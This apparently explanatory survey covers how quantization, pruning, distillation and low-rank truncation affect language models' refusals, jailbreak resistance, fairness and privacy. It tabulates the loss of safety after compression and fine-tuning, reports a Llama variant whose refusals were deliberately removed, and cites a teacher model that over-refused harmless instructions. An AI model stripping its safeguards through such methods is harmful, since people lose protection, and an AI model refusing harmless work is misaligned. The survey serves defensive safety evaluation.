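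A lower refusal rate after compression doesn't prove that compression pushes a model towards compliance. The rate can also fall because the model started with far more refusals than compliant answers. For example, a model might refuse 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and comply with 50. If compression flips 2% of the refusals and 10% of the compliant answers, the model loses 19 refusals and gains 5. Its refusal rate falls by 1.4 points, even though each compliant answer was five times as likely to flip. Shewale and colleagues found this pattern in their reward models, where originally wrong decisions were more likely to flip but there were more right ones to lose.

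A harder test used 1,260 maths problems, each with one correct solution and three persuasive wrong ones. After simple 4-bit rounding, the reward models with fewer than 8 billion weights made 146 new mistakes and corrected 54 old ones. The 8-billion-weight model showed no clear change. With another 4-bit format and another family of models, corrections outnumbered new mistakes. A harder test can reveal a loss that does not show up in ordinary comparisons, but not for every compression method.

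### Lower margins, smaller margins or more noise

In the illustration, compression subtracts 1.5 from every margin. Compression could instead shrink the average margin proportionally, or leave the average unchanged and add noise. All three effects can produce the same result on a plain test but different results under stress.

| Effect of compression | Refusals of plain requests | Refusals under a stress of 2 |
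|---|---|---|
| None (the original) | 99.997% | 97.7% |
| Lowers every margin by 1.5 | 99.4% | 69.1% |
| Shrinks the average margin to 62.5% of its size, with the noise still at 1 | 99.4% | 89.4% |
| Raises the noise from 1 to 1.6 | 99.4% | 89.4% |

A tester who has only the plain result can't tell whether the build will refuse 69% or 89% of the stressed requests. So it matters which of these effects real compression has, and the published accounts differ.

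*Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, August 2026) argues that quantization shrinks margins. According to Khan and Tiwari's *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), the paper proposes that the new margin is roughly c × m + b, where m is the original margin and c is usually below one, and that this line predicts flip rates for sixteen language models. Shrinking alone cannot flip a decision, because a positive margin multiplied by a positive number stays positive. A flip also requires a downward shift (a negative b) or some noise.

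Khan and Tiwari then fitted the same line to Laya, a different sort of model with 421 million weights. Laya reads a text and a question and gives a probability to each of several named options. They fitted the line on half of 1,494 artificial test items and used it to predict the flips in the other half. In the table, the slope corresponds to c and the offset to b.

| Build of Laya | Slope | Offset | Noise around the line | Decisions changed |
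|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6-bit | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 4-bit | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3-bit | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |
| Top 8 layers removed | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 2.4% |

Rounding lowered the margins by a roughly constant amount, with almost no proportional shrinkage, and added noise that grew faster than the offset. At 4 bits, a decision with an original margin of 3 ends up at about 2.6 on average, which is two standard deviations above zero, so it flips about 2% of the time. A decision with an original margin of 1 ends up at about 0.6 on average and flips about a third of the time.

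Removing layers shrank the margins to about a ninth of their size, but it changed fewer decisions than 4-bit rounding did. The noise was also small, and a decision stays the same when the noise is smaller than its margin. The fitted line predicted that 11.6% of decisions would flip in this build, but only 2.4% did, so the simple account works for rounding but not for removing layers.

Part of the downward offset may come from how Khan and Tiwari defined the margin. After compression, they compared the option the original model had chosen with the best of all the others. Random errors will tend to make the best of those others score higher than before, even if the errors have no overall direction. Felicio tracked the same two words throughout and found no downward shift near a tie. So it is still unclear whether ordinary rounding shifts refusals in one direction, and studies of Laya can't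 settle this for chat models.

How much error Laya could absorb depended heavily on the kind of question. On questions like those it had trained on, its median margin was 5.7, and 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of its decisions. On 800 questions from public benchmarks, which were unlike anything in its training, the median margin was 0.7 and the same rounding changed 21.4%. Of those 171 changed decisions, 52 went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right. Laya was not much better than guessing on these questions, so the changes reduced its accuracy only slightly. If a chat model is similarly unsure about harmful requests in an unfamiliar form, it may have little margin on the requests an attacker would try.

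Training a model to refuse with larger margins may not help it survive more compression. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments that changed the training labels of small classification networks so that their typical margin, relative to the overall size of their outputs, varied by up to five times. The amount of error the networks could tolerate moved by at most 16%. Whether errors grew as they passed through the layers mattered more. At each layer, an error inherited from an earlier layer was multiplied by 1.01 to 1.05 in networks rounded only after training, and by 0.96 to 0.98 in networks trained with rounding. Over sixteen layers, a factor of 1.05 roughly doubles an error and a factor of 0.96 roughly halves it.

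This is consistent with the finding that decisions with small margins flip first. That finding applies within one model, where the margin helps to show which decisions are at risk. A larger margin doesn't make one model safer than another if its noise is also larger, so a tester comparing reserve across models needs to measure both the margin and the noise.

### Why some inputs fail under many methods

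The noise also differs from one input to another. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, ran 10,000 web documents through four language models of 7 to 70 billion weights and through 3-bit and 4-bit copies made with several methods. For each document, they recorded how much the average log-probability of the actual text fell in the copies. Different methods tended to cause large losses on the same documents, with an average correlation of 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods. When each method's worst-affected tenth of documents was compared, two methods typically shared about two thirds of them, against the one tenth expected by chance.

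The original model offers a clue about which documents compression will harm most. As a text passes through the network, each layer adds to a running list of numbers. Documents for which these numbers were small in the last layers tended to lose most. This is surprising, because large numbers multiply rounding errors and so should do more harm. Chang and colleagues traced the reversal to a step that rescales the list before the next calculation. This step damps a few extreme values, so a list without many extremes comes out larger overall, and the coarse weights then multiply its larger numbers at layer after layer.

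If refusals follow the same pattern, a team whose 4-bit model fails on certain harmful requests may not fix those failures by switching to another 4-bit method, but it could look for risky prompts in the original model before compressing it. However, Chang and colleagues did not test refusals, and compression can make a document much less probable without changing any of the model's decisions. They also found that compression affected rare facts and unusual texts less than common ones, which conflicts with the finding that it removes rare answers first. A team therefore can't yet safely assume that compression adds more noise to unusual harmful requests.

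### Larger models and the comparison with brain reserve

Brain reserve predicts that a larger system can lose more before anyone notices. *Too Big to Fail* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GPT-2 models of several sizes by switching off attention heads and measuring how much worse the models became at predicting text. Larger models had to lose a larger share of their heads before they degraded as much as smaller ones, which the paper compares to brain and cognitive reserve. Having more heads doesn't by itself explain the result, because the comparison is between shares.

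*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied one ability, copying patterns from earlier in a text. Its experiments replaced the output of the five heads most active in this task with an average value. The measured effect was only 4.7% in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large, and the paper describes these larger models as extreme cases of compensation. But five heads are less than 1% of the 720 in GPT-2-large, so some of the apparent resilience may only reflect that a smaller share of the heads was disrupted.

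Quantized reward models follow a similar pattern. In Shewale and colleagues' study, the noise from one 4-bit format was 34% of the spread of the margins in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion weights) and 10% in the largest (8 billion). The share of decisions within reach of that noise, meaning less than 2σ from a tie, fell from 24.9% to 7.0%, and the flip rate fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

These results fit reserve theory's prediction that symptoms start later, but they provide little evidence about the faster decline it predicts afterwards. They also concern only text prediction, copying and scoring, and a model that tolerates a lot of error on these tasks may not tolerate much when deciding whether to refuse a request.

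### Why safety might have less to spare than capability

A model first learns language and facts from a huge amount of text, then usually learns what to decline in a much shorter stage of fine-tuning. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, tested whether compression undoes this safety training. They stored both the weights and the numbers passing between layers in 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding the weights alone. The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, and the average over eleven general tests. The 4-bit columns show results for OSTQuant, the existing method that kept the most safety.

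| Model | Safety before fine-tuning | Safety after fine-tuning | Safety at 4 bits | General accuracy after fine-tuning | General accuracy at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 68.0 | 65.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 62.3 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 68.7 | 67.0 |

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 lost about two fifths of the safety gain from fine-tuning, and their safety scores fell further than their general accuracy. Llama 2, the third model, lost less in safety (1.1 points) than in general accuracy (2.2 points). The safety test measured how well the models answered questions about safety, not whether they refused requests.

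Wee and colleagues attribute the safety loss to the goal that compression methods pursue. Most methods try to keep the model's outputs close to the original's on ordinary text, and they weight every word equally. Wee and colleagues argue that the effect of safety training is concentrated in the few words where the fine-tuned model differs most from the earlier, untuned one, so a method can match the original almost everywhere and still miss those words. They tested this by adding a term to the goal that steers the compressed model away from the untuned model at those words. The safety score rose from 57.5 to 60.1 for Llama 3.1, from 48.9 to 49.7 for Llama 2, and from 66.5 to 66.8 for Qwen2. The last two gains are so small that they only weakly support the explanation.

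Rounding might also erase a small training update, just as 0.04 and 0.02 both became 0.00 on the earlier grid with a step of 0.1. But a weight that moves from 0.24 to 0.26 crosses a boundary on that grid, so its rounded value jumps from 0.2 to 0.3. When weights lie evenly between the allowed values, an update of 0.02 moves one in five of them by the full 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is still 0.02, so an update spread across many weights can survive rounding with some added noise, while one that depends on a precise pattern in a few weights may not. At 8 bits over the same range, the step would be about 0.006, and the update would change the rounded value of every weight in the example.

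This mechanism could bring back knowledge that a model was trained to forget, because developers usually make only slight changes in such retraining to protect the model's other abilities. Wee and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which quantized models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that the originals had unlearned. This result concerns forgotten knowledge rather than refusals, but it is the most direct evidence that compression can reverse a late stage of training. The damage is also unmeasured rather than undetectable, because asking the compressed model the old questions would reveal it.

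Another possible weakness is that refusals depend heavily on their first few tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. The model bases each new token on those it has already written, so a reply that begins "I can't help" usually continues as a refusal, and one that begins "Sure, here is" usually complies. A changed token at the start can therefore decide the whole reply, while a changed word in the middle of a long explanation often does no harm.

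The same fact could make refusals sturdier. Suppose that each token has a 1% chance of a flip that ruins the answer. A proof that needs 200 correct tokens in a row survives 13% of the time, while a refusal that depends on one token survives 99% of the time. A short decision is fragile only if its margin is small. The flip studies above measured exam answers, maths, encyclopaedia text and scores, so they don't show whether the first tokens of a refusal have smaller margins than other important tokens. A tester could find out by measuring the margins of both kinds of token in the original model, then checking which tokens flip in the compressed one.

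## Choosing a compression method

A team that has to shrink a model usually starts from the memory and computing time it has. *UNICOMP* reports both for Llama 3.1 8B. The original takes up 15 gigabytes on disk, and a 4-bit build takes up 5.4. A version distilled to half the size takes up 8.5 gigabytes and runs almost twice as fast as the original, but making it takes an estimated 120 to 140 hours on about 256 data-centre chips, compared with 10 to 17 minutes for the 4-bit build. Setting half the weights to zero takes less than five minutes, but in these tests the file stayed at 15 gigabytes, and the model became much faster only when the zeros followed a regular pattern. The effect on safety depends on what each method changes in the model and on the text that guides the changes.

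### How quantization methods choose the rounded values

Round-to-nearest, the simplest method, rounds each weight separately, as in the earlier example with a step of 0.10. It needs no sample text and ignores how much the model relies on each weight.

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded to make up for the error so far. To work out the adjustments, it runs calibration text through the model and records which inputs tend to be large together. Suppose two weights are both 0.04 and their inputs are always equal in the calibration text. Round-to-nearest turns both weights into 0.00, so when both inputs are 1, the weights' combined contribution falls from 0.08 to zero. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.00, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.08 to 0.10, which reduces the error from 0.08 to 0.02.

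This correction works only while the two inputs vary together. If a harmful request makes the first input 0 and the second 1, the original weights contribute 0.04, round-to-nearest gives 0.00 and GPTQ gives 0.10. GPTQ's error is then 0.06, compared with 0.04 for round-to-nearest.

AWQ uses calibration text to find the weights that multiply large inputs, and rounds those more finely. Suppose a weight of 0.34 has a typical input of 10, so it contributes 3.4. Rounding the weight to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.3, which contributes 3.0. AWQ might first double the weight to 0.68 and halve the input to 5, which leaves their product unchanged. The weight then rounds to 0.7 and contributes 3.5, so the error falls from 0.4 to 0.1. This stops working if the enlarged weight becomes the largest in its group, because the rounding step then grows for the whole group.

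The program llama.cpp, which reads GGUF files, has its own formats. In its common 4-bit format, Q4_K, each block of 32 weights has its own step size and minimum. The software tries several pairs of these values for each block and keeps the pair with the smallest error. The popular Q4_K_M variant stores some matrices in 6 bits. These formats work without calibration text, though a publisher can add an importance matrix computed from such text.

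The calibration text is often ordinary prose. A model card on FriendliAI's site lists 128 samples of WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia articles, for one AWQ build, and notes that publishers rarely document what text they used. Encyclopaedia articles contain no harmful requests or refusals, so the procedure does not directly protect the weights that matter for refusing.

Changing the calibration text can make a large difference. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual web text with maths and science questions, a pruned Llama model solved 55% of a set of school maths problems instead of 37%. With AWQ, the new text did not clearly improve maths, but it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 80% to 55%. Evidently, an ability can suffer when the calibration text leaves it out. They did not test refusals, so the risk to safety is plausible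 but unproven. The safety term that Wee and colleagues added to the rounding goal addresses the same risk.

### The search for a safest quantization method

The first broad audits made the choice look simple. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) applied five compression techniques to three models and measured eight aspects of trustworthiness, including ethics and fairness. Quantizing a model to 4 bits preserved its trustworthiness, but quantizing to 3 bits or removing half the weights lowered it significantly. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined toxic language, stereotypes and false answers in models of the Llama 2 generation. Later researchers summarise it as finding that extreme quantization did unpredictable harm, mostly to protected groups.

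Since then, auditors have tested newer models and more methods, and looked more closely at how models answer harmful requests. Their results no longer support the general claim that 4-bit compression is safe. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, assembled 1,067 difficult prompts and used a judge that agreed with human experts on 92% of replies. The table shows the share of safe replies from 4-bit builds in the first version of their study. QUIK keeps the most influential weights at higher precision. QuIP# replaces each group of weights with the closest entry in a fixed list.

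| Build | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. With about a thousand prompts, a gap of one or two points could be chance, but QUIK's loss of 8.4 points on Mistral is too large to be chance. The extended version of the audit covers 66 quantized variants, made with four methods that round a finished model and two that retrain it, and no method was consistently the safest. A team therefore has to compare a few builds of its own model rather than rely on a ranking of methods from someone else's.

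The audit also weakens earlier evidence from SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test that Wee and colleagues used. It included a version of Llama from which other researchers had deliberately removed the ability to refuse. This version gave safe replies to the difficult prompts only 63% of the time, but it scored 73.9 on SafetyBench, the same as the original. A model can lose its refusals and still answer questions about safety correctly, so a SafetyBench score should carry little weight in choosing a compression method.

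In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that quantization did more damage in Korean and Arabic. An audit in English alone may therefore make a quantized model look safer than it is for people who use it in other languages.

### Quantization-aware training

The methods described so far round a model after it has been trained. Quantization-aware training lets the model adjust to the rounding. During training, the software computes each answer with rounded weights, compares it with the desired answer, and updates a more precise copy of the weights. The update is hard to calculate because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, ignores the rounding when it calculates the update.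 QLoRA, a related method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the rounded weights and trains small extra matrices alongside them.

The adjustment can recover lost quality, but it requires training data, and fine-tuning on harmless text is known to weaken refusals even in uncompressed models. Quantized models may be more vulnerable. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* reports that they lose safety much more easily during fine-tuning than full-precision models do, because rounding error first shifts the model away from safe behaviour and then distorts the path of training.

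*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on two chat models, using ten harmless conversations for the methods that need training data. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version of the models complied with. It includes AQLM, which rounds weights in groups after training and then fine-tunes the result, for comparison.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, 4-bit | Llama 2 7B, 8-bit | Gemma 7B, 4-bit | Gemma 7B, 8-bit |
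|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (16-bit) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| AQLM | 18.5% | 17.1% | 25.3% | 23.7% |
| LLM-QAT (retrains all weights) | 16.9% | 15.1% | 20.7% | 18.4% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 41.7% | 39.4% | 37.1% |

The 8-bit builds are almost as unsafe as the 4-bit ones, although 8-bit rounding adds very little error. This suggests that the fine-tuning caused most of the safety loss. The choice of data matters even more. When ten harmful examples replaced the harmless ones, the 4-bit AQLM build of Llama complied with 77.4% of requests.

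Researchers disagree about whether such results show that quantization-aware training is generally riskier than rounding a finished model. Al Hakim and colleagues cite this study among their evidence that it is. Chen and colleagues, who ran the study, conclude that quantization-aware training is usually safer, provided the data are harmless. They base this partly on AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning and had a compliance rate of 42.4% on Llama. But they tested AWQ with a sampling setting that makes replies more erratic, and the original model complied with 29.8% of requests under that setting. AWQ therefore added 12.6 points and LLM-QAT added 16.6, so the figures don't show that retraining is safer. AWQ also added 9.3 points at 8 bits under the same setting. This is surprising because 8-bit rounding error is so small, and it suggests that some of these differences come from the test itself.

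Kharinaev and colleagues' extended audit also found QLoRA and straight-through training less safe. A third party without the developer's safety data therefore has good reason to avoid retraining, or to test the retrained model with particular care. This concern applies less to a developer that trains with 4-bit weights itself, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, because it can include safety training in the same stage.

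### Seven techniques on the same tests

*UNICOMP* is the broadest comparison across kinds of compression, covering seven techniques and more than 40 datasets, 30 of them on reliability. Besides AWQ and GPTQ, von Rad and colleagues tested SmoothQuant, which stores both the weights and the numbers passing between layers in 8 bits. For pruning, they removed half the weights with either Wanda, which removes weights that are small and have small inputs, or SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights much as GPTQ does. For distillation, they used Minitron, which removes or narrows layers before training the student, and Low-Rank Clone, which derives the student's weights from simplified versions of the teacher's.

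The safety score combines three tests, which measure how often a model resists jailbreaks, how often it refuses plainly harmful requests (misuse), and how well it handles harmless requests that sound dangerous. Von Rad and colleagues divide the compressed model's result on each test by the original model's, then average the three ratios. The table shows the first two results separately, in percent.

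| Build | Llama 3.1 8B, misuse | Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks | Qwen2.5 7B, misuse | Qwen2.5 7B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87 | 87 | 91 | 87 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 87 | 78 | 89 | 78 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 89 | 37 | 88 | 60 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 87 | 92 | 90 | 80 |
| Wanda, any half of the weights | 78 | 91 | 86 | 35 |
| Wanda, two in every four | 60 | 91 | 84 | 82 |
| SparseGPT, any half of the weights | 80 | 87 | 82 | 35 |
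| SparseGPT, two in every four | 68 | 91 | 79 | 82 |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 36 | 88 | – | – |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 36 | 88 | – | – |
| Low-Rank Clone | – | – | 81 | 35 |

On plainly harmful requests, quantization changed the refusal rate by at most three points. Pruning lowered it by 7 to 27 points on Llama and 5 to 12 on Qwen, and distillation lowered it by 51 points on Llama and 10 on Qwen.

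Some of these losses don't show in the average score. Llama pruned with Wanda in the regular pattern still has a safety score of 96 out of 100, although its refusals of harmful requests fell from 87% to 60%. It gained on the other two tests, but its gain on harmless requests may only mean that it refuses fewer requests of every kind.

GPTQ may have caused masked damage in Llama, but the jailbreak figures are doubtful. The GPTQ build refused plain requests as often as the original, while its measured resistance to jailbreaks fell from 87% to 37%. A small classifier labelled the replies in all three safety tests, and on jailbreaks it agreed with human labels in only 8 of 13 checked cases. It misread replies in unusual formats, such as a refusal with numbers in place of letters. The results also contain odd patterns. Three different Qwen builds scored exactly 35.00 on 1,300 prompts, and Qwen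 was far more resistant to jailbreaks after pruning in the regular pattern than after pruning without it, even though the regular pattern does more damage to most abilities. GPTQ's drop is a reason to test GPTQ builds with jailbreaks, but it isn't enough evidence that the method weakens their resistance.

Minitron's version with fewer layers answered 60.9% of MMLU questions correctly, almost the same as the original's 61.4%, but refused only 36% of plainly harmful requests. A direct safety test reveals this damage, so it isn't masked, but a team that checked only MMLU would not measure it. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much performance and how much safety a compressed model retained (−0.04, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation).

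A compressed model can keep refusing harmful requests and still get worse in other ways. AWQ preserved Llama's refusals of plain requests but only 68% of its fairness score, which measures stereotypes and unequal treatment of groups, though it preserved all of Qwen's. Minitron kept 54% to 71% of Llama's truthfulness score and 62% to 70% of its privacy score, both well below the quantized models. The safety and reliability results come from two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. Von Rad and colleagues tested larger models only for capability.

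### Low-rank truncation

Evidence on low-rank truncation is thin. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) compressed Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B with three low-rank methods. The compressed models did not reveal more of the private data in their training text, but they were more likely to reveal personal details a user had mentioned earlier in a conversation. They treated groups less equally when predicting people's incomes. They also became worse at judging whether everyday actions were wrong, though they partly recovered when the prompt included worked examples.

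Asante and colleagues also found that truncation generally made models more robust to small misleading changes in a text, but they measured robustness by how much accuracy dropped when the changes were present. The compressed models may therefore not have given more correct answers on the changed text. For example, a model that falls from 90% to 60% counts as less robust than one that falls from 65% to 50%, even though the first is more accurate both with and without the changes.

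None of these tests measured refusals of harmful requests. The Llama model was also a base version, without the training that teaches a chat model to refuse, so it would have refused few such requests even before compression. A team that uses low-rank truncation on a chat model has to test refusals itself.

### What a distilled model learns about safety

Distillation fits the comparison with brain damage poorly. Quantization and pruning damage a model that can already refuse, but a distilled student may start from random weights, from parts of its teacher or from a different model. Any safety it doesn't inherit from those weights has to come from the training data. If the data lack refusals, the student's failures aren't evidence of how much damage the teacher could tolerate.

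The best-known recent distilled models come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It trained existing Qwen and Llama models on text written by R1, its large reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Researchers have compared the distilled models with R1, with the original Qwen and Llama models, and with other models of similar size. Each comparison measures something different.

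Comparing the distilled model with its teacher shows whether safety transferred along with ability, which matters to someone who would otherwise run the teacher. Comparing it with the starting model shows whether distillation removed safety that was already there. Someone choosing a model to deploy may care only about how it compares with other models of the same size, but that comparison can't show what caused a difference.

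*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) allows the first two comparisons. On a test of recognising risky content, six R1 students averaged 74.0%, against 76.2% for their starting models, so distillation lowered the average by about two points. The six students and R1 together averaged 73.6%. If that is a simple average of seven scores, R1 scored about 71%, slightly below its students' average. The Llama model with its refusals removed shows that recognising risky content is easier than refusing to produce it.

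Tests of actual replies found larger problems. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that two R1 students with 7 and 8 billion weights gave harmful replies more than 30% of the time, notably more often than ordinary aligned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This compares the students with alternative models, not with their own starting models. If a student's starting model had no safety training, the gap shows that distillation failed to add safety, not that it removed any.

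*aiXamine* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause because it compares students trained differently from the same base model. R1 distillation reduced resistance to adversarial prompts to nearly zero, while the procedure used for the Cogito models reduced it only moderately. The R1 student's internal activity became almost unrelated to the base model's, but the Cogito student's remained similar. *aiXamine* attributes the loss to off-policy distillation, in which the student learns from text that another model wrote instead of from corrections to its own replies.

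A student model can remain unsafe even when it is trained only on the teacher's safe answers. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes students that still produced harmful replies after training on R1's safe responses. The final answers in that training data were safe, but the reasoning before them sometimes didn't identify a request as harmful, went back and forth on whether to help, or included dangerous details. A team that filters distillation data needs to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

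Distilling on harmless data can also make an aligned student less safe. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilling on ordinary tasks made aligned students more useful but more likely to comply with harmful requests. Its experiments trained only small added matrices, so the size of the effect may differ when all the weights are trained.

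Distillation can transfer safety to the student model when it is designed to. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher was a model adjusted to refuse almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students learned safer behaviour without copying that over-refusal. Step-by-step reasoning does not in itself make a model less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models with 56 jailbreak techniques, and the three safest were all reasoning models. However, it also warns that distillation may systematically degrade safety.

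Someone who wants R1's reasoning on less hardware could also quantize R1 itself. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, a version with an average of 2.51 bits per weight reasoned almost as well as the original. It would still need over 200 gigabytes of memory, and the study did not test safety.

### Weighing the methods

For a chat model that already refuses reliably, the evidence favours quantizing the finished model to 8 or 4 bits. Quantization needs few resources, and it changed refusals of plain requests least in *UNICOMP*. A team can also make several quantized builds in an afternoon and keep the safest. The other methods make sense when their savings justify a full safety evaluation and probably some safety training. In the table, "small" means 13 billion weights or fewer.

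| Method | For | Against | Where the safety evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizing a finished model | Fast and cheap; 4-bit builds in *UNICOMP* kept their refusals of plain requests | The safest method differs between models; calibration text may lack refusals; resistance to jailbreaks is uncertain | Mostly small models |
| Quantization-aware training | Lets the model adapt to rounding; works well if the developer includes safety training | Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even with harmless data | Small models only in Chen and colleagues' figures |
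| Pruning | Very quick to apply; a regular pattern of zeros speeds up the model on suitable chips | Fewer refusals in every *UNICOMP* test of plain requests; large losses in reasoning | Small models only in *UNICOMP* |
| Low-rank truncation | Smaller matrices run on ordinary hardware | Less fair, and more likely to reveal personal details; no refusal tests in Asante and colleagues' study | Small models only |
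| Distillation | Fast, small models; can teach safety if the data include it | Expensive; students may lose refusals or never learn them; safe answers can hide unsafe reasoning | Small models only in *UNICOMP*; tests of R1 students include a model with 32 billion weights |

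## Choosing how far to compress

After choosing a method, a team has to choose a level, usually 8, 4, 3 or 2 bits per weight. Results at 4 bits give a rough idea of what to expect at 3 if losses grow gradually, but if losses arrive suddenly, a model that does well at 4 bits may still do badly at 3.

Bit counts are a misleading scale for choosing how far to compress, because each bit removed more than doubles the step between allowed values. The earlier example grid ran from −0.60 to 0.90, with a step of 0.10 at 4 bits. At 3 bits, eight allowed values leave seven gaps, so the step is 1.50 / 7, or about 0.21. At 2 bits the step is 0.50, and a weight of 0.04 is rounded to −0.10, which reverses its sign. Even a safety loss strictly proportional to the step size would therefore grow by more with each bit removed.

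### Capability at each level

In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 76 quantized builds on eleven benchmarks. To allow for lucky guesses, they calculated retention, the share of the original model's lead over random guessing that a build keeps. If guessing scores 25%, the original model scores 75% and the build scores 50%, retention is 50%. The table gives retention, in percent, for GPTQ builds of five Qwen3 models.

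| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

The larger models start to lose ability later and then lose it faster, as reserve theory predicts. Between 3 and 2 bits, the largest model loses 80 points and the smallest loses 24. This is because size, like the extra reserve of the hypothetical patient Ben, stops helping once the damage is severe, so all five models end up close to guessing.

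The choice of quantization method matters most when going from 4 bits to 3. The median loss over that step was 43.7 points with round-to-nearest, 12.7 with GPTQ, 10.8 with AWQ and 5.9 with SpQR, which keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Performance at 3 bits also fell much less on common-sense questions than on questions that required knowledge or reasoning.

Such drops can occur without a breaking point. In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training. The loss in average log-probability was roughly proportional to 1 / P^5.5, where P is the number of bits. This is a smooth curve, yet the loss grows 4.9-fold from 4 to 3 bits and another 9.3-fold from 3 to 2. However, the main fit used only 4, 3 and 2 bits, which are too few levels to rule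 out a break between them. Ouyang and colleagues also accept that other curves may fit as well.

### Why 4-bit rounding does so little harm

Rounding adds an error at every layer, but these errors don't necessarily build up enough to reduce accuracy much. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format without calibration, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 points. They then rounded a copy of the network with random weights. Its weights changed by almost the same proportion, but the error in its final layer was 5.5 times as large as in the trained network.

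In the trained model, the new error that a layer adds tends to point against the error from earlier layers, so the two partly cancel. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues kept each new error the same size but changed its direction so that it no longer opposed the earlier error. Doing this in half of the 64 layers almost tripled the final error relative to the signal.

This resembles active reserve in the brain. Researchers have also measured the mechanism and switched it off, which is rarely possible in human studies of reserve. But it arises during ordinary training, before the weights are rounded, and not in response to the damage.

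The protection is also incomplete. Benchmark accuracy barely moved, but the most likely next token changed at 8% to 13% of positions. Chen and colleagues separately analysed the roughly 0.3% of positions where the error grew too large for the cancellation to offset.

### Signal degradation and computation collapse

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by much of the team behind the retention figures, investigated whether a 2-bit failure is just a worse version of a 4-bit failure. Models had to complete factual sentences such as "The capital of France is". Llama 3.1 8B got 7,777 of these right. Its 4-bit GPTQ build missed 2,116 of those (27%), and the 4-bit builds of three other models missed about 12%. These losses are larger than those on most benchmarks, partly because the builds had to rank the exact word first instead of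 choosing from a short list. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero.

In most of the 4-bit errors, the right word was still among the five most likely. At 2 bits, the right word's rank fell into the thousands, and the builds mostly produced common words such as "the".

Zhou and colleagues looked for where the answer got lost by applying the model's last step, which turns internal numbers into word probabilities, to the output of every layer. In the 4-bit failures, the right word gained probability in the middle and later layers, but not enough to become the most probable word. In the 2-bit builds, its probability didn't rise at any layer.

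They then patched the quantized models by copying in the original model's activations (its internal numbers) for one word at one layer. In the 4-bit model, patching the subject of the sentence ("France") at an early layer restored much of the right answer's probability, so the later layers could still use clean activations. Patching barely raised that probability in the 2-bit model.

The likely reason is the gates, which switch parts of a layer on or off depending on whether an incoming number is positive or negative. At 2 bits, more than 30% of these numbers had the wrong sign, so the layer activated mostly the wrong parts. Most of the numbers kept the correct sign at 4 bits.

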